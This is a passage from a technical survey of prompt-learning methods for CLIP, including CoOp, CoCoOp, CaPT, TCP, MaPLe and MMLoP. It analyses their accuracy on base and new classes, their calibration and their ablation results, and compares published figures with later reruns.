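CoOp can lose accuracy on new classes because only the base classes, those used in training, contribute to the gradient for its context vectors. A step that separates "dog" from "cat" also moves the class vectors for "wolf" and "fox", because their prompts use the same context vectors. Suppose a picture of a wolf has a cosine similarity of 0.29 with "wolf" and 0.27 with "fox", and training shifts these to 0.27 and 0.28. CLIP now labels the picture "fox", and nothing in training corrects the error because the loss has no term for either class.

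Later results fit this account. In *MaPLe*, Khattak, Rasheed and colleagues (2022) retrained CoOp with different settings, including 10 passes over the data instead of 200. The retrained version recovered 6.8 of the 11 points lost on new classes but did 1.8 points worse on base classes. Marouf and colleagues found that the gradient of the classification loss opposes the gradient of a penalty for moving away from CLIP's original class vectors.

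### The conflicting evidence on context length

If CoOp overfits because it has too many trainable parameters, a shorter context should do better on new classes. Zhou and colleagues found a hint of this in 2021, when four context vectors did better than 16 on most ImageNet variants, and they thought less overfitting was the likely reason. But those variants contain the same classes as ImageNet, so they don't test performance on new ones.

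In 2022, Zhou and colleagues tried 4, 8 and 16 context vectors in CoCoOp, their successor to CoOp, which uses a small network to adjust the prompt to each image. Accuracy on base classes barely changed, but longer contexts were clearly better on new classes. When they trained CoOp on ImageNet, however, using 60 vectors instead of four lowered new-class accuracy from 67.88% to 65.34% and slightly reduced base accuracy.

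Khattak and colleagues then found the opposite of the CoCoOp result. In MaPLe, which trains prompts in both of CLIP's encoders, longer prompts left accuracy on base classes about the same but reduced it on new classes. They too took this as a sign of overfitting.

Lengthening the prompt changed different things in these experiments. Going from 4 to 16 vectors quadruples the number of trainable values in CoOp but adds only about 18% in CoCoOp, where most of the trainable values are in the small network. In MaPLe, a longer prompt adds vectors in each of nine layers of both encoders. The 60-vector run is further complicated because 60 vectors can't all start as "a photo of a", an initialization that helped on both halves in the CoCoOp experiments.

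Marouf and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on CoOp itself, from four datasets. They trained CoOp with 8 and 16 vectors and compared the results with the four-vector scores from 2022. That comparison makes longer contexts look better, but they also retrained the four-vector version for another experiment. The table shows H for all four sets of results, averaged over three runs, with the mean of the four datasets in the last column.

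| Context vectors | Flowers102 | Caltech101 | StanfordCars | EuroSAT | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (published in 2022) | 74.06 | 93.73 | 68.13 | 68.69 | 76.15 |
| 4 (retrained) | 80.51 | 94.42 | 71.98 | 71.18 | 79.52 |
| 8 | 77.84 | 92.19 | 68.35 | 69.95 | 77.08 |
| 16 | 79.40 | 95.34 | 70.21 | 72.29 | 79.31 |

The 16-vector prompt has no advantage over the retrained four-vector prompt. The batch sizes may differ between these runs, so small differences mean little. There is therefore no good evidence that the choice between 4 and 16 vectors matters much to CoOp on new classes. Retraining the four-vector prompt raised the mean by 3.4 points, which suggests that the training settings matter more than length and that the 2022 figures may overstate CoOp's weakness.

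### When all the classes compete

The base-to-new test reveals which half of the classes each image belongs to, which a user wouldn't normally know. With that information, a better prompt would be unnecessary, because one could use CoOp for the base classes and the hand-written prompt for the new ones. This would give accuracies of 82.69% and 74.22%, or an H of 78.2. CoCoOp, which was designed to solve CoOp's problem with new classes, reached an H of 75.83.

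In practice, a picture of a wolf arrives without a label and "dog" is one of the possible answers. The separate test would count the picture as correct if "wolf" beat "fox", even if "dog" had a higher cosine than either. Zhou and colleagues therefore also ran a joint test, in which every image competes against all the class names. They still trained only on base classes. The average accuracies over the 11 datasets were:

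- 65.22% for zero-shot CLIP
- 65.55% for CoOp
- 69.13% for CoCoOp

Each of the three is about 7 points below the mean of that method's two separate accuracies. Some of that drop is unavoidable when the number of candidates doubles. CoOp leads CLIP by a third of a point, which is a small gain from training on 16 labelled images per base class. CoOp should do better than this average if most of a user's pictures show base classes, and worse if most show new classes.

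*DeCoOp* (2024) names this setting open-world prompt tuning and uses an analysis of StanfordCars to identify two difficulties. The model has to tell base classes from new ones, and the new classes from each other. The separate test measures only the second difficulty.

*OpenworldAUC* (2025) treats the two difficulties as two stages. A detector first gives each image a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to show a base class. Images that score above a threshold go to a classifier for base classes, and the rest go to a classifier for new classes. An image sent to the wrong classifier can't be labeled correctly, because its class isn't among that classifier's options. If the detector is right for 90% of images and the classifiers are right for 80% of the images correctly sent to them, overall accuracy is 72%. The base-to-new test leaves out the first stage, which is equivalent to having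 a perfect detector.

### Confidence on new classes

Users could tolerate lower accuracy on new classes if the model's confidence fell along with it. The usual measure of how well confidence matches accuracy is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If a bin holds 100 images, each classified with 90% confidence, and 75 of them are classified correctly, its error is 15 percentage points.

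*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026) studied seven prompt-learning methods on the 11 datasets and found that the prompts tend to make CLIP underconfident on base classes and overconfident on new ones. *M-PFT* (Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with nine methods and 15 datasets. On new classes, CoOp had an expected calibration error of 12.63 points, against 4.43 for zero-shot CLIP.

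One possible explanation is that training changes accuracy more than confidence. If accuracy on new classes falls by 11 points and confidence stays the same, calibration error can rise by up to 11 points. The measured rise is 8.2 points. On base classes, accuracy rises by 13 points and confidence may lag behind. However, the accuracies and calibration errors come from different experiments, so the match is only suggestive.

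Ahamed and colleagues propose a geometric explanation instead. On their account, training pushes the class vectors closer together, which limits how confident CLIP can be on base classes. It also moves the vectors away from their original positions, which causes false confidence on new classes. The first claim rests on a bound. When two class vectors are at an angle θ, the logarithm of the ratio between the classes' probabilities can't exceed 2 sin(θ/2)/τ. But this bound is very loose. With τ = 0.01, it allows two classes' probabilities to differ by a factor of more than a million even when their vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Ahamed and colleagues also acknowledge that the correlation across datasets is weak for base classes.

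Their remedy adds two terms to the training loss, one that pushes class vectors apart and one that holds them near their original positions. On average, it lowers the calibration error on new classes. In a further analysis, widening the angles between class vectors reduced the ECE on base classes to 2.49 points. Sharifdeen and colleagues also combine two kinds of penalty, because separation alone can increase the error on new classes. Widening the margin between the top two classes makes the model more confident even when the top class is wrong.

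Adjusting the temperature τ after training can't fix both problems. A lower τ would raise confidence on base classes, where it is too low, but also on new classes, where it is already too high. Using a different τ for each half would again require knowing which half an image belongs to. CoOp's calibration errors also make the model's confidence less useful as the detector in the two-stage scheme, where high confidence would indicate a base class, because they bring the confidence levels of the two halves closer together.

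## CoCoOp: a prompt that changes with each image

CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization) adapts the prompt to each image that CLIP classifies. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2022 to recover the accuracy that CoOp loses on new classes. They expected such a prompt to overfit less to the base classes and to learn more about the task as a whole. They compared this to image captioning, in which a model describes each image instead of assigning it to one of a fixed list of classes.

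### How the image enters the prompt

CoCoOp keeps CoOp's M context vectors and adds a small neural network called the Meta-Net. The image encoder turns the picture into its usual vector x of 512 numbers. The Meta-Net, h, takes x as input and returns another vector of 512 numbers, π = h(x). CoCoOp adds this vector to every context vector:

v_m(x) = v_m + π, for m = 1, …, M

The prompt for class i is then

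tᵢ(x) = [v₁(x), v₂(x), …, v_M(x), cᵢ]

CoCoOp uses the same scoring rule as CoOp, with g(tᵢ(x)) in place of g(tᵢ), so the image now affects both vectors in each cosine similarity. The class vector for "dog", which is the same for every image in CoOp, shifts a little from one image to the next.

The Meta-Net has two layers. The first compresses the 512 numbers to 32 and sets any negative results to zero, and the second expands the 32 numbers back to 512. The small middle size keeps the network small. The layers have 512 × 32 + 32 × 512 = 32,768 weights, and four context vectors add 2,048 values, for a total of 34,816. Khattak and colleagues give the total as 35,360 because they also count the 32 + 512 = 544 biases, which are constants the layers add to their outputs. By either count, CoCoOp trains about 17 times as many values as CoOp.

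With a separate network for each context vector, the image could have shifted the four vectors in different directions. Zhou and colleagues used a single network because four would need four times as many weights.

Training adjusts the context vectors and the Meta-Net together and leaves CLIP unchanged. Because π enters every context vector, its gradient is the sum of theirs:

∂L/∂π = Σ_m ∂L/∂v_m(x)

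Backpropagation carries this gradient into the Meta-Net's weights. The loss is the same as CoOp's and compares only base classes, so Zhou and colleagues needed experiments to show the benefit they expected. Because the prompt depends on the image, it can also respond to a trigger hidden there, which attackers can use to build a backdoor.

### The cost of a separate prompt for each image

CoOp sends one prompt per class through the text encoder and compares the resulting class vectors with every image in the batch. CoCoOp needs a new set of prompts for each image, so with 1,000 classes and a batch of 32 images, it encodes 32,000 prompts, while CoOp encodes 1,000. During training, the computer has to keep the intermediate results for all these prompts in memory until it has computed the gradients.

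Zhou and colleagues therefore trained CoCoOp on one image at a time, so that each step encodes only as many prompts as a CoOp step, and made only 10 passes over the data to save time. Even so, one pass over ImageNet with 16 images for each of its 1,000 classes requires encoding 16 million prompts, compared with half a million for CoOp in batches of 32. Yao's *TCP* paper, which presents a later method, lists training times of 6 milliseconds per image for CoOp and 160 for CoCoOp.

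The extra work continues after training, because a CoCoOp user can't store the class vectors, as a CoOp user can, and has to encode every class again for each image. For ImageNet's 50,000 test images, that comes to 50 million prompts instead of 1,000. Khattak and colleagues found that, with batches of 100 images, CoOp classified 1,353 images per second, about 90 times as many as CoCoOp's 15.1.

Their figures for smaller batches are harder to trust. They list CoCoOp as faster than CoOp on single images (64.6 images per second against 13.8), although CoCoOp does more work. They also describe CoCoOp's speed as constant across batch sizes, but the values they list range from 15.1 to 114.7.

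### Accuracy on base and new classes

In the base-to-new test, CoCoOp averaged 80.47% on base classes and 71.69% on new ones. Its harmonic mean (H) of 75.83 is about 4 points above those of both CoOp and zero-shot CLIP. The table shows CoCoOp's results in per cent, averaged over three runs, and the differences in points from the other two methods on new classes.

| Dataset | Base | New | H | New, compared with CoOp | New, compared with zero-shot CLIP |
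|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.98 | 70.43 | 73.10 | +2.55 | +2.29 |
| SUN397 | 79.74 | 76.86 | 78.27 | +10.97 | +1.51 |
| OxfordPets | 95.20 | 97.69 | 96.43 | +2.40 | +0.43 |
| Food101 | 90.70 | 91.29 | 90.99 | +9.03 | +0.07 |
| Caltech101 | 97.96 | 93.81 | 95.84 | +4.00 | −0.19 |
| StanfordCars | 70.49 | 73.59 | 72.01 | +13.19 | −1.30 |
| DTD | 77.01 | 56.00 | 64.85 | +14.82 | −3.90 |
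| EuroSAT | 87.49 | 60.04 | 71.21 | +5.30 | −4.01 |
| UCF101 | 82.33 | 73.45 | 77.64 | +17.40 | −4.05 |
| Flowers102 | 94.87 | 71.75 | 81.71 | +12.08 | −6.05 |
| FGVCAircraft | 33.41 | 23.71 | 27.74 | +1.41 | −12.58 |
| Average | 80.47 | 71.69 | 75.83 | +8.47 | −2.53 |

CoCoOp was more accurate than CoOp on the new classes of all 11 datasets, but less accurate on the base classes of nine. Averaged over all 11, its base-class accuracy was 2.22 points lower, with the largest drops on cars (7.63) and aircraft (7.03).

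CoCoOp was less accurate than the hand-written prompts on the new classes of seven datasets, which Zhou and colleagues listed as a limitation. The aircraft dataset accounts for almost half of the average deficit, 1.14 of the 2.53 points. It is also the only dataset where CoCoOp has a lower H than both CoOp and zero-shot CLIP.

The deficit depends heavily on what the hand-written prompt contains. On four datasets, the prompt is only "a photo of a [CLASS]", the same words CoCoOp starts training from, and CoCoOp is on average 0.6 points more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on new classes. On the other seven, the prompt includes a hint about the subject, such as "a type of flower", and CoCoOp is on average 4.3 points less accurate. So training did little or no harm to CoCoOp's starting prompt, but it often failed to make up for the missing hint.

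### Is the image responsible for the gain?

Zhou and colleagues concluded from these results that prompts conditioned on the image generalise better. But CoCoOp has more trainable parameters than CoOp, and the two had different training schedules. Either difference could also have raised its accuracy on new classes.

Zhou and colleagues used the 60-vector version of CoOp to test whether the number of trainable values matters. This version has 30,720 of them, nearly as many as CoCoOp. On new ImageNet classes it was 5.1 points less accurate than CoCoOp and worse even than four-vector CoOp, so the extra size alone did not help. However, they ran this control only on ImageNet, where CoOp had lost almost no accuracy on new classes to begin with. Size also seems to matter little for CoCoOp itself. Khattak and colleagues later enlarged its Meta-Net until CoCoOp had about as many trainable values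 as their own method, MaPLe, which trains 3.55 million. This was roughly 100 times CoCoOp's original number, but accuracy on new classes rose by only 0.33 points, to 72.02%.

The training schedule matters much more. Khattak and colleagues retrained CoOp for only 10 passes, with settings close to CoCoOp's. The retrained prompt reached 70.02% accuracy on new classes, so the change of settings alone produced 6.80 points of CoCoOp's 8.47-point gain over CoOp, or about four fifths. It also reached 80.85% on base classes, slightly higher than CoCoOp.

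Zhou and colleagues shortened the training because CoCoOp was slow and used a lot of memory. Most of the improvement appears to come from this shorter training, and CoOp can get the same benefit from it without the Meta-Net.

The settings did not match exactly. Khattak and colleagues used batches of four images, so their CoOp took a quarter as many steps as CoCoOp, and their learning rate was 0.0035. The remaining 1.67 points could come from adapting the prompt to each image, from these differences in settings, or from chance variation between runs.

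A second group, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), obtained a similar result in *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*. They trained CoOp for 10 passes and measured 69.68% on new classes, two points below CoCoOp's published result. Most of the gap comes from three datasets, where CoCoOp leads by 5.5 points on cars, 6.5 on textures and 6.9 on aircraft. On the other eight datasets its average lead is 0.4 points, and the briefly trained CoOp is slightly ahead on flowers, food and Caltech101.

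Zhang and colleagues also tested the image's role more directly. They kept CoCoOp's architecture but replaced the image vector x with a random vector ζ. They drew ζ once and used it for every image in training and testing, so the Meta-Net received no information about the image. Averaged over the 11 datasets, this version was more accurate than CoCoOp on both base and new classes.

The random noise ζ is a fixed input, so the Meta-Net's output h(ζ) is the same vector for every image and the prompt does not vary. After training, one could add h(ζ) to the four context vectors and discard the Meta-Net, leaving an ordinary CoOp prompt. The experiment therefore shows that a fixed prompt can do better than CoCoOp if it is trained through an extra network.

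This raises the question of why the extra network should help. The noise version and plain CoOp can arrive at exactly the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from the path that training takes. One candidate is that π shifts all the context vectors together. If the last layer of the Meta-Net receives a fixed vector u of 32 numbers, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes π through that layer by

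Δπ = −η (‖u‖² + 1) Σ_m ∂L/∂v_m

where the 1 comes from the bias. In plain CoOp, each context vector moves only along its own gradient. The Meta-Net adds a movement that all of them share, which may steer training towards different solutions. Zhang and colleagues' comparison does not isolate this effect.

The table puts the controls next to the original methods. All accuracies are averages over the 11 datasets, in per cent.

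| Method | Base | New | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.34 | 74.22 | 71.70 |
| CoOp, original settings | 82.69 | 63.22 | 71.66 |
| CoOp, 10 passes (Khattak and colleagues) | 80.85 | 70.02 | 75.04 |
| CoOp, 10 passes (Zhang and colleagues) | 80.82 | 69.68 | 74.84 |
| CoCoOp | 80.47 | 71.69 | 75.83 |
| CoCoOp with a larger Meta-Net | 80.14 | 72.02 | 75.86 |

Shorter training accounts for most of CoCoOp's gain on new classes, and the noise experiment suggests that the rest does not require the image.

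### Other ways to use the image

These results concern CoCoOp's way of using the image, which adds the same vector to every context vector of every class. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Oriented Multi-Modal Mutual Leaning for Vision-Language Models*, argued that this makes the classes harder to tell apart, because a picture of a dog adds the same information to the prompt for "cat" as to the prompt for "dog". They measured only a small distance in CoCoOp between the prompt for the correct class and those for other classes.

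Such a shift would be useless if it raised every class's cosine by the same amount, since the probabilities would not change. Sharing a vector between classes does not by itself cause this, because all classes also share CoOp's context vectors, which can still move each class vector differently.

Long and colleagues' alternative adjusts each class's prompt separately. It compares the prompt with each image patch, averages the patches with more weight on the similar ones, and adds the result to that prompt only. The method reached 83.01% on base classes and 75.72% on new ones, where it beat CoCoOp by 4 points. It is unclear how much of this comes from the prompts, because the method also uses the text to adjust the image features. It also keeps CoCoOp's main drawback, since the prompts still differ from image to image.

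*CoPL* (Goswami, Karanam and colleagues, 2023) likewise replaces the single image vector with vectors for individual patches, and gives each context vector its own weight. It reports an average accuracy of 75.6% on new classes, 3.9 points above CoCoOp, but its figures for the individual datasets average only 70.1%. That average is below CoCoOp's mainly because accuracy on EuroSAT is only 34.2%. Without EuroSAT, CoPL leads CoCoOp by less than a point.

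Researchers still generate prompts from images. Cui, Zhang and colleagues do this for biomedical classification in *BiomedCCPL*, and they attribute poor accuracy on new classes to misleading cues that a model picks up from its training classes.

### Conditioning on class names instead

Zhang and colleagues used the same experimental design to look for a better input to the Meta-Net. They tried three besides noise:

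- the average image vector of the whole task, meaning all base classes or all new classes
- the average image vector of each class, which gives every class its own prompt
- the text vector of each class name, which CLIP's text encoder supplies

All three beat CoCoOp. The class averages did better than the task average, which suggests that the prompt benefits from information about individual classes. But both kinds of average require images of the new classes, which the base-to-new test does not allow, so Zhang and colleagues used them only as reference points. Class names are always available, and they worked nearly as well as the class averages.

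Zhang and colleagues built a method called CaPT (Class-adaptive Prompt Tuning) on this result. It turns each class name into a text vector eᵢ and passes it through a Meta-Net with the same two-layer design as CoCoOp's. The context vectors for class i are then

v_m(eᵢ) = v_m + h(eᵢ)

CaPT gives each class its own context, as the class-specific version of CoOp does, but it learns to generate the context vectors from the class name. A user can add the class "wolf" without any pictures of wolves by passing the word through the encoder and the Meta-Net to get its context.

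Because the prompts no longer depend on the image, the user can again compute the class vectors once and store them. Adding CaPT to CoOp increased training time from 6,161 to 6,165 seconds and classification time from 2.78 to 2.83 milliseconds per image.

CaPT also changes the loss so that training does not push similar base classes too far apart. Zhang and colleagues measured the two changes in turn, with 10 passes each time:

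| Method | Base | New | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 80.82 | 69.68 | 74.84 |
| With class-name conditioning | 81.35 | 72.94 | 76.91 |
| With class-name conditioning and the new loss (CaPT) | 81.32 | 73.92 | 77.44 |

Class names account for 3.26 of the 4.24 points gained on new classes, and base accuracy also rises slightly. Accuracy on new classes rose by 17.4 points for aircraft and 10.3 for satellite images, and these two datasets account for almost 60% of the average gain. It fell slightly on ImageNet and Food101. CaPT's average accuracy on new classes is 73.92%, still just below zero-shot CLIP's 74.22%.

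When Zhang and colleagues replaced CLIP's text encoder as the source of CaPT's text vectors with three sets of word vectors made from text alone, accuracy on new classes fell to between 71.25% and 71.89%. This is still above plain CoOp, but about half of the gain or more is lost. CLIP's vector for a class name is closely related to the class vector that zero-shot CLIP uses, so CaPT may work partly by feeding the original classifier back into the prompt, and not only by adding information about the class.

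*TCP* (Yao, Zhang and Xu, 2023) conditioned prompts on class names to protect accuracy on new classes before CaPT did, although Zhang and colleagues describe CaPT as the first method to do so. Yao, Zhang and Xu argued that information about a single image does little to improve how the classes lie relative to one another, which is what a classifier needs. TCP takes the class vector that CLIP computes from the hand-written prompt, passes it through a two-layer network, and reshapes the output into a set of vectors for that class. These vectors enter the text encoder at a middle layer, where they replace those produced from the learned context.

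TCP scored 84.13% on base classes and 75.36% on new ones, a harmonic mean of 79.51%. In Yao and colleagues' own run, CoOp scored 82.38% and 67.96%. Much of TCP's gain on new classes comes from a penalty on class vectors that move away from CLIP's originals. In the same comparison, a fixed prompt trained with this penalty but without class-aware vectors scored 80.73% on base classes and 73.6% on new ones. The class-aware vectors therefore seem to add about 3.4 points on base classes and 1.8 on new ones, although the two methods may differ in other settings too.

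CaPT's results show a similar overlap. Zhang and colleagues raised H by 2.60 points when they added CaPT to plain CoOp, but by only 0.85 when they added it to the fixed prompt with the penalty. The penalty and the class-name vectors both bring CLIP's original knowledge of the classes into training, so a prompt that already has one of them gains less from the other.

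## MaPLe: linked prompts in the image and text encoders

CoOp and CoCoOp add learned prompts only to CLIP's text encoder, so they change the class vectors but leave the image vector x as it is in zero-shot CLIP. If CLIP gives two kinds of farmland nearly the same image vector, a text prompt can do little to separate them. MaPLe (Multi-modal Prompt Learning), which Khattak and colleagues introduced in 2022, also adds learned vectors to the image encoder, so training can change x. A later method, AdvMaPLe, trains the same kind of prompts on adversarial images.

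MaPLe also adds deep prompting. CoOp adds its vectors once, at the input of the text encoder, while MaPLe adds new ones at each of the first nine layers of both encoders. Khattak and colleagues credit *Visual Prompt Tuning* (2022) with the idea of deep prompts in an image encoder. Their own contribution was to prompt both of CLIP's encoders and link the two sets of prompts.

### One layer at a time

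The first text layer receives two learned vectors, followed by the fixed word embeddings of "of a" and the class name. The learned vectors start as the embeddings of "a photo", so before training the prompt is "a photo of a [CLASS]".

A linear map turns each of these two text prompts, each a vector of 512 numbers, into an image prompt of 768 numbers, the width of the image encoder's layers. The first image layer processes 199 vectors: the two image prompts, the 196 patch vectors and the class token, an extra vector from which the encoder computes x at the end.

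Within a layer, the prompts change the word vectors, the patch vectors and the class token. MaPLe then discards the layer's outputs at the prompt positions and inserts new prompts for the next layer, but the changes to the other vectors remain. After the ninth layer, MaPLe stops replacing the prompts, and the last ones pass through layers 10 to 12 like any other vectors.

For layer ℓ, from 1 to 9, the two steps are

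[ – , W′] = T_ℓ([P_ℓ, W])

[c′, E′, – ] = V_ℓ([c, E, F_ℓ(P_ℓ)])

T_ℓ and V_ℓ are CLIP's frozen text and image layers. W stands for the word vectors, E for the patch vectors and c for the class token, and a prime marks their values after the layer. Dashes mark discarded outputs. P_ℓ holds the layer's two text prompts, and F_ℓ is the linear map, F_ℓ(p) = A_ℓp + b_ℓ. The equations reduce to CoOp when there are only text prompts, and only at the first layer.

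MaPLe uses the same loss, encoder and 16 images per base class as CoOp does in the base-to-new test. Khattak and colleagues trained it for five passes over the data in batches of four, using SGD with a learning rate of 0.0035. As with CoOp, a user can compute the class vectors once and store them.

### What the linear maps contribute

MaPLe trains far more parameters than CoOp or CoCoOp, and 99.7% of them are in the maps. Each map has 512 × 768 = 393,216 weights and 768 biases, so the nine maps have 3,545,856 parameters. The text prompts add 9 × 2 × 512 = 9,216, for a total of 3,555,072, which Khattak and colleagues report as 3.55 million.

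After training, a user can compute the 18 image prompts, store them and delete the maps, which aren't needed for classification. The remaining text and image prompts contain 9 × 2 × (512 + 768) = 23,040 numbers.

The maps don't restrict the image prompts either. A linear map with a bias can send two different vectors of 512 numbers to any two vectors of 768 numbers, and each of MaPLe's maps handles only two prompts. A version that learned its image prompts separately could therefore learn the same prompts as MaPLe. As with the noise-fed Meta-Net in CoCoOp, any benefit from the maps must come from how they affect training.

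The link changes that path through the gradient. If p is a text prompt and q = A_ℓp + b_ℓ is its image prompt, the full gradient for p is

∂L/∂p + A_ℓᵀ ∂L/∂q

where the first term comes through the text encoder and the second through the image encoder. Every change to a text prompt also moves its image prompt. Khattak and colleagues expected this to make the two encoders adapt together instead of finding separate solutions.

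### Accuracy, and which parts produce it

MaPLe averaged 82.28% on base classes and 75.14% on new ones over the 11 datasets, for a harmonic mean (H) of 78.55, which is 2.72 points above CoCoOp's. When the image style changes but the classes stay the same, its average lead over CoCoOp is only 0.37 points.

Unlike CoOp and CoCoOp, MaPLe also beat the 74.22% average on new classes of zero-shot CLIP, which uses hand-written prompts. MaPLe was ahead on seven of the 11 datasets in the published figures, although the paper's text gives the number as six. Most of its lead comes from EuroSAT, which accounts for 9.18 of the 10.15 points gained in total across the datasets. On the other ten, MaPLe's average lead is 0.1 points.

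Khattak and colleagues also trained versions of MaPLe with parts of the design missing. The table gives their average accuracies in per cent and the number of layers that received prompts.

| Version | Layers | Base | New | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked prompts, first layer only | 1 | 80.10 | 73.52 | 76.67 |
| Image prompts only | 12 | 80.24 | 73.43 | 76.68 |
| Text prompts only | 12 | 81.72 | 73.81 | 77.56 |
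| Both, unlinked | 12 | 82.15 | 74.07 | 77.90 |
| Both, linked by one shared map | 9 | 82.29 | 74.34 | 78.11 |
| Both, linked by nine maps (MaPLe) | 9 | 82.28 | 75.14 | 78.55 |

CoOp with short training, which had an H of 75.04, is a fair baseline. Deep text prompts alone raise H by 2.52 points, adding image prompts raises it by another 0.34, and linking the two adds 0.65. The size of each contribution depends on the order in which the components are added. Adding linked prompts at just the first layer raises H by 1.63 points over the same baseline, and extending them to nine layers adds another 1.88. Depth contributes the most in either order, although the paper's title and argument emphasise using both encoders.

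Using image prompts alone reduces computation from about 167 billion operations to 18 billion, because the class vectors stay fixed and the text encoder doesn't have to run again.

#### Is the link worth its parameters?

The unlinked version has 31,488 trainable values. MaPLe has 113 times as many and gains 1.07 points on new classes. When all nine layers share one map, the total falls to about 0.4 million and the gain on new classes to 0.27 points. These differences are small for averages of three runs, and Khattak and colleagues give no standard deviations.

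The comparison also changes depth along with the link, because the unlinked version has prompts at 12 layers and MaPLe has them at nine. Khattak and colleagues found that MaPLe itself worked best at nine. In *MMLoP*, a smaller method of the same kind, Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2026) found that going from nine layers to 11 lowered accuracy on new classes by 1.27 points, which is more than MaPLe's link appears to add. The published ablations don't include an unlinked version with prompts at nine layers, which would separate the effect of the link from that of depth.

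MaPLe's advantage also depends on the baseline. Ghiasvand and colleagues list an unlinked version with 84.21% on base classes and 71.79% on new ones, an H of 77.51. MaPLe scores 3.35 points higher than that version on new classes but almost two points lower on base classes.

Further results suggest that not every link between the encoders helps. When Khattak and colleagues reversed the maps, so that image prompts produced the text prompts, H fell to 77.10, below the unlinked version. They suggest that H fell because mapping 768 numbers down to 512 loses information, but this is doubtful, since such a map can still send two image prompts to any two text prompts. The text prompts' different starting values are also unlikely to be the cause, because starting MaPLe from random vectors lowered H by only 0.03. Adding unlinked prompts to MaPLe's linked ones lowered H to 77.94, which removed most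 of the link's apparent gain.

### Where MaPLe beats CoCoOp

MaPLe was more accurate than CoCoOp on the new classes of all 11 datasets, by 3.45 points on average. EuroSAT, where it led by 13.19 points, and FGVCAircraft, where it led by 11.90, account for 66% of that gain. Its lead on the other nine datasets averaged 1.43 points.

Khattak and colleagues argue that MaPLe helps most with pictures unlike those CLIP saw in pretraining. When they compared it with CoCoOp class by class, MaPLe did better on rarer categories, such as annual and permanent crop land, while CoCoOp did better on some common ones, such as elephants and ceiling fans. They also measured the average cosine similarity between class vectors. On EuroSAT it was 0.83 for CoOp and 0.69 for MaPLe, but on the action dataset UCF101 it was nearly equal, at 0.63 and 0.62. This fits MaPLe's large gain on satellite images, but it doesn't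 explain the gain on aircraft, because they didn't measure similarity there.

Later experiments only partly reproduce the two large leads. *DePT* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reran both methods with MaPLe's published code and each method's original settings. The table compares accuracy on new classes in the original papers and in the reruns. The averages are computed from the individual datasets.

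| New classes | CoCoOp, original | MaPLe, original | Lead | CoCoOp, rerun | MaPLe, rerun | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGVCAircraft | 23.71 | 35.61 | 11.90 | 32.70 | 36.47 | 3.77 |
| EuroSAT | 60.04 | 73.23 | 13.19 | 63.63 | 66.73 | 3.10 |
| Other nine, average | 78.32 | 79.75 | 1.43 | 77.36 | 78.68 | 1.32 |
| All eleven, average | 71.69 | 75.14 | 3.45 | 72.05 | 73.76 | 1.71 |

On the aircraft dataset, MaPLe's result stayed about the same and CoCoOp's rose by 9 points, so the original CoCoOp figure was probably unusually low. On EuroSAT, MaPLe's lead shrank mainly because its own score fell by 6.5 points. The lead on the other nine datasets hardly changed. MaPLe's advantage over CoCoOp on new classes therefore looks real but about half as large as first reported. In the rerun, MaPLe's average on new classes is slightly below zero-shot CLIP's 74.22%.

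EuroSAT is the noisiest of the datasets, but it still strongly affects the averages. *ProCAP* (2026), a newer prompt-learning method, averages 85.43% on base classes and 77.61% on new ones. EuroSAT alone accounts for 42% of its lead over MaPLe's original result on new classes.

#### Fewer training images

*Plug-and-play Class-aware Knowledge Injection for Prompt Learning with Visual-Language Model* (2026) includes reruns of both methods with one and four images per class instead of 16, on all the datasets except ImageNet. With four images, accuracy on new classes averages 75.4% for MaPLe and 75.3% for CoCoOp. MaPLe's two large leads shrink to 37.2% against 36.7% on aircraft and 76.4% against 73.2% on EuroSAT. Its advantage is now on the base classes, where it averages 77.9% and CoCoOp 74.7%.

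The same paper's 16-shot table does show large leads on both datasets. But those results almost match the originally published figures, and the paper does not mark them as reruns, so they are weak evidence that the original figures are reproducible.

With one training image per class, MaPLe scored 53.8% on EuroSAT's base classes, below zero-shot CLIP, and 60.6% on the new classes, where CoCoOp scored 75.4%. When Dimitrovski and colleagues trained on all ten EuroSAT classes, also with one image each, MaPLe outperformed CoCoOp, 77.00% to 49.53%.

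The length of training may explain the contradiction. With one image per class, half of EuroSAT's classes provide only five training images. If the reruns followed MaPLe's recipe of five passes through the data in batches of four, training ended after at most ten steps. Dimitrovski and colleagues made 50 passes, or at least 100 steps. MaPLe's prompts in the deeper layers are randomly initialised and may need more than ten steps to become useful. If so, users with very few images would need more passes.

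In 16-shot tests, Dimitrovski and colleagues found that MaPLe beat CoCoOp on all nine aerial and satellite datasets, by 4.5 points on average. On EuroSAT, MaPLe scored 92.80% and CoCoOp 78.10%. Both methods made the same number of passes over the training data, so training length can't explain the gap. The tests covered only classes used to train the prompts. Together with the four-shot reruns, the results suggest that prompts in the image encoder help more reliably with trained classes than with new ones.

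### Speed

MaPLe avoids CoCoOp's main practical drawback, its slowness. In Khattak and colleagues' speed test with batches of 100, MaPLe classified 1,365 images per second, about as many as CoOp, because the two extra vectors in each image layer add little to the 197 already there. It also needs half as many training passes as CoCoOp. Ghiasvand and colleagues later measured its average training time at 7.8 minutes per dataset on one graphics card.

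### The same design with 11,556 parameters

MMLoP uses four prompts in each of nine layers of both encoders but trains only about 1/308 as many values as MaPLe. In each layer, the text prompts are u₁t, u₂t, u₃t and u₄t, where t is a learned vector of 512 numbers. The image prompts are u₁s, u₂s, u₃s and u₄s, where s is a learned vector of 768 numbers. The four multipliers are also learned, and both encoders use the same ones. Each layer therefore has 4 + 512 + 768 = 1,284 trainable values, and nine layers have 11,556.

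MMLoP links the encoders through the shared multipliers. Unlike MaPLe's maps, these limit the prompts that training can reach. For example, if the second text prompt is twice as long as the first, the second image prompt must also be twice as long as the first.

Ghiasvand and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | Base | New | H |
|---|---|---|---|
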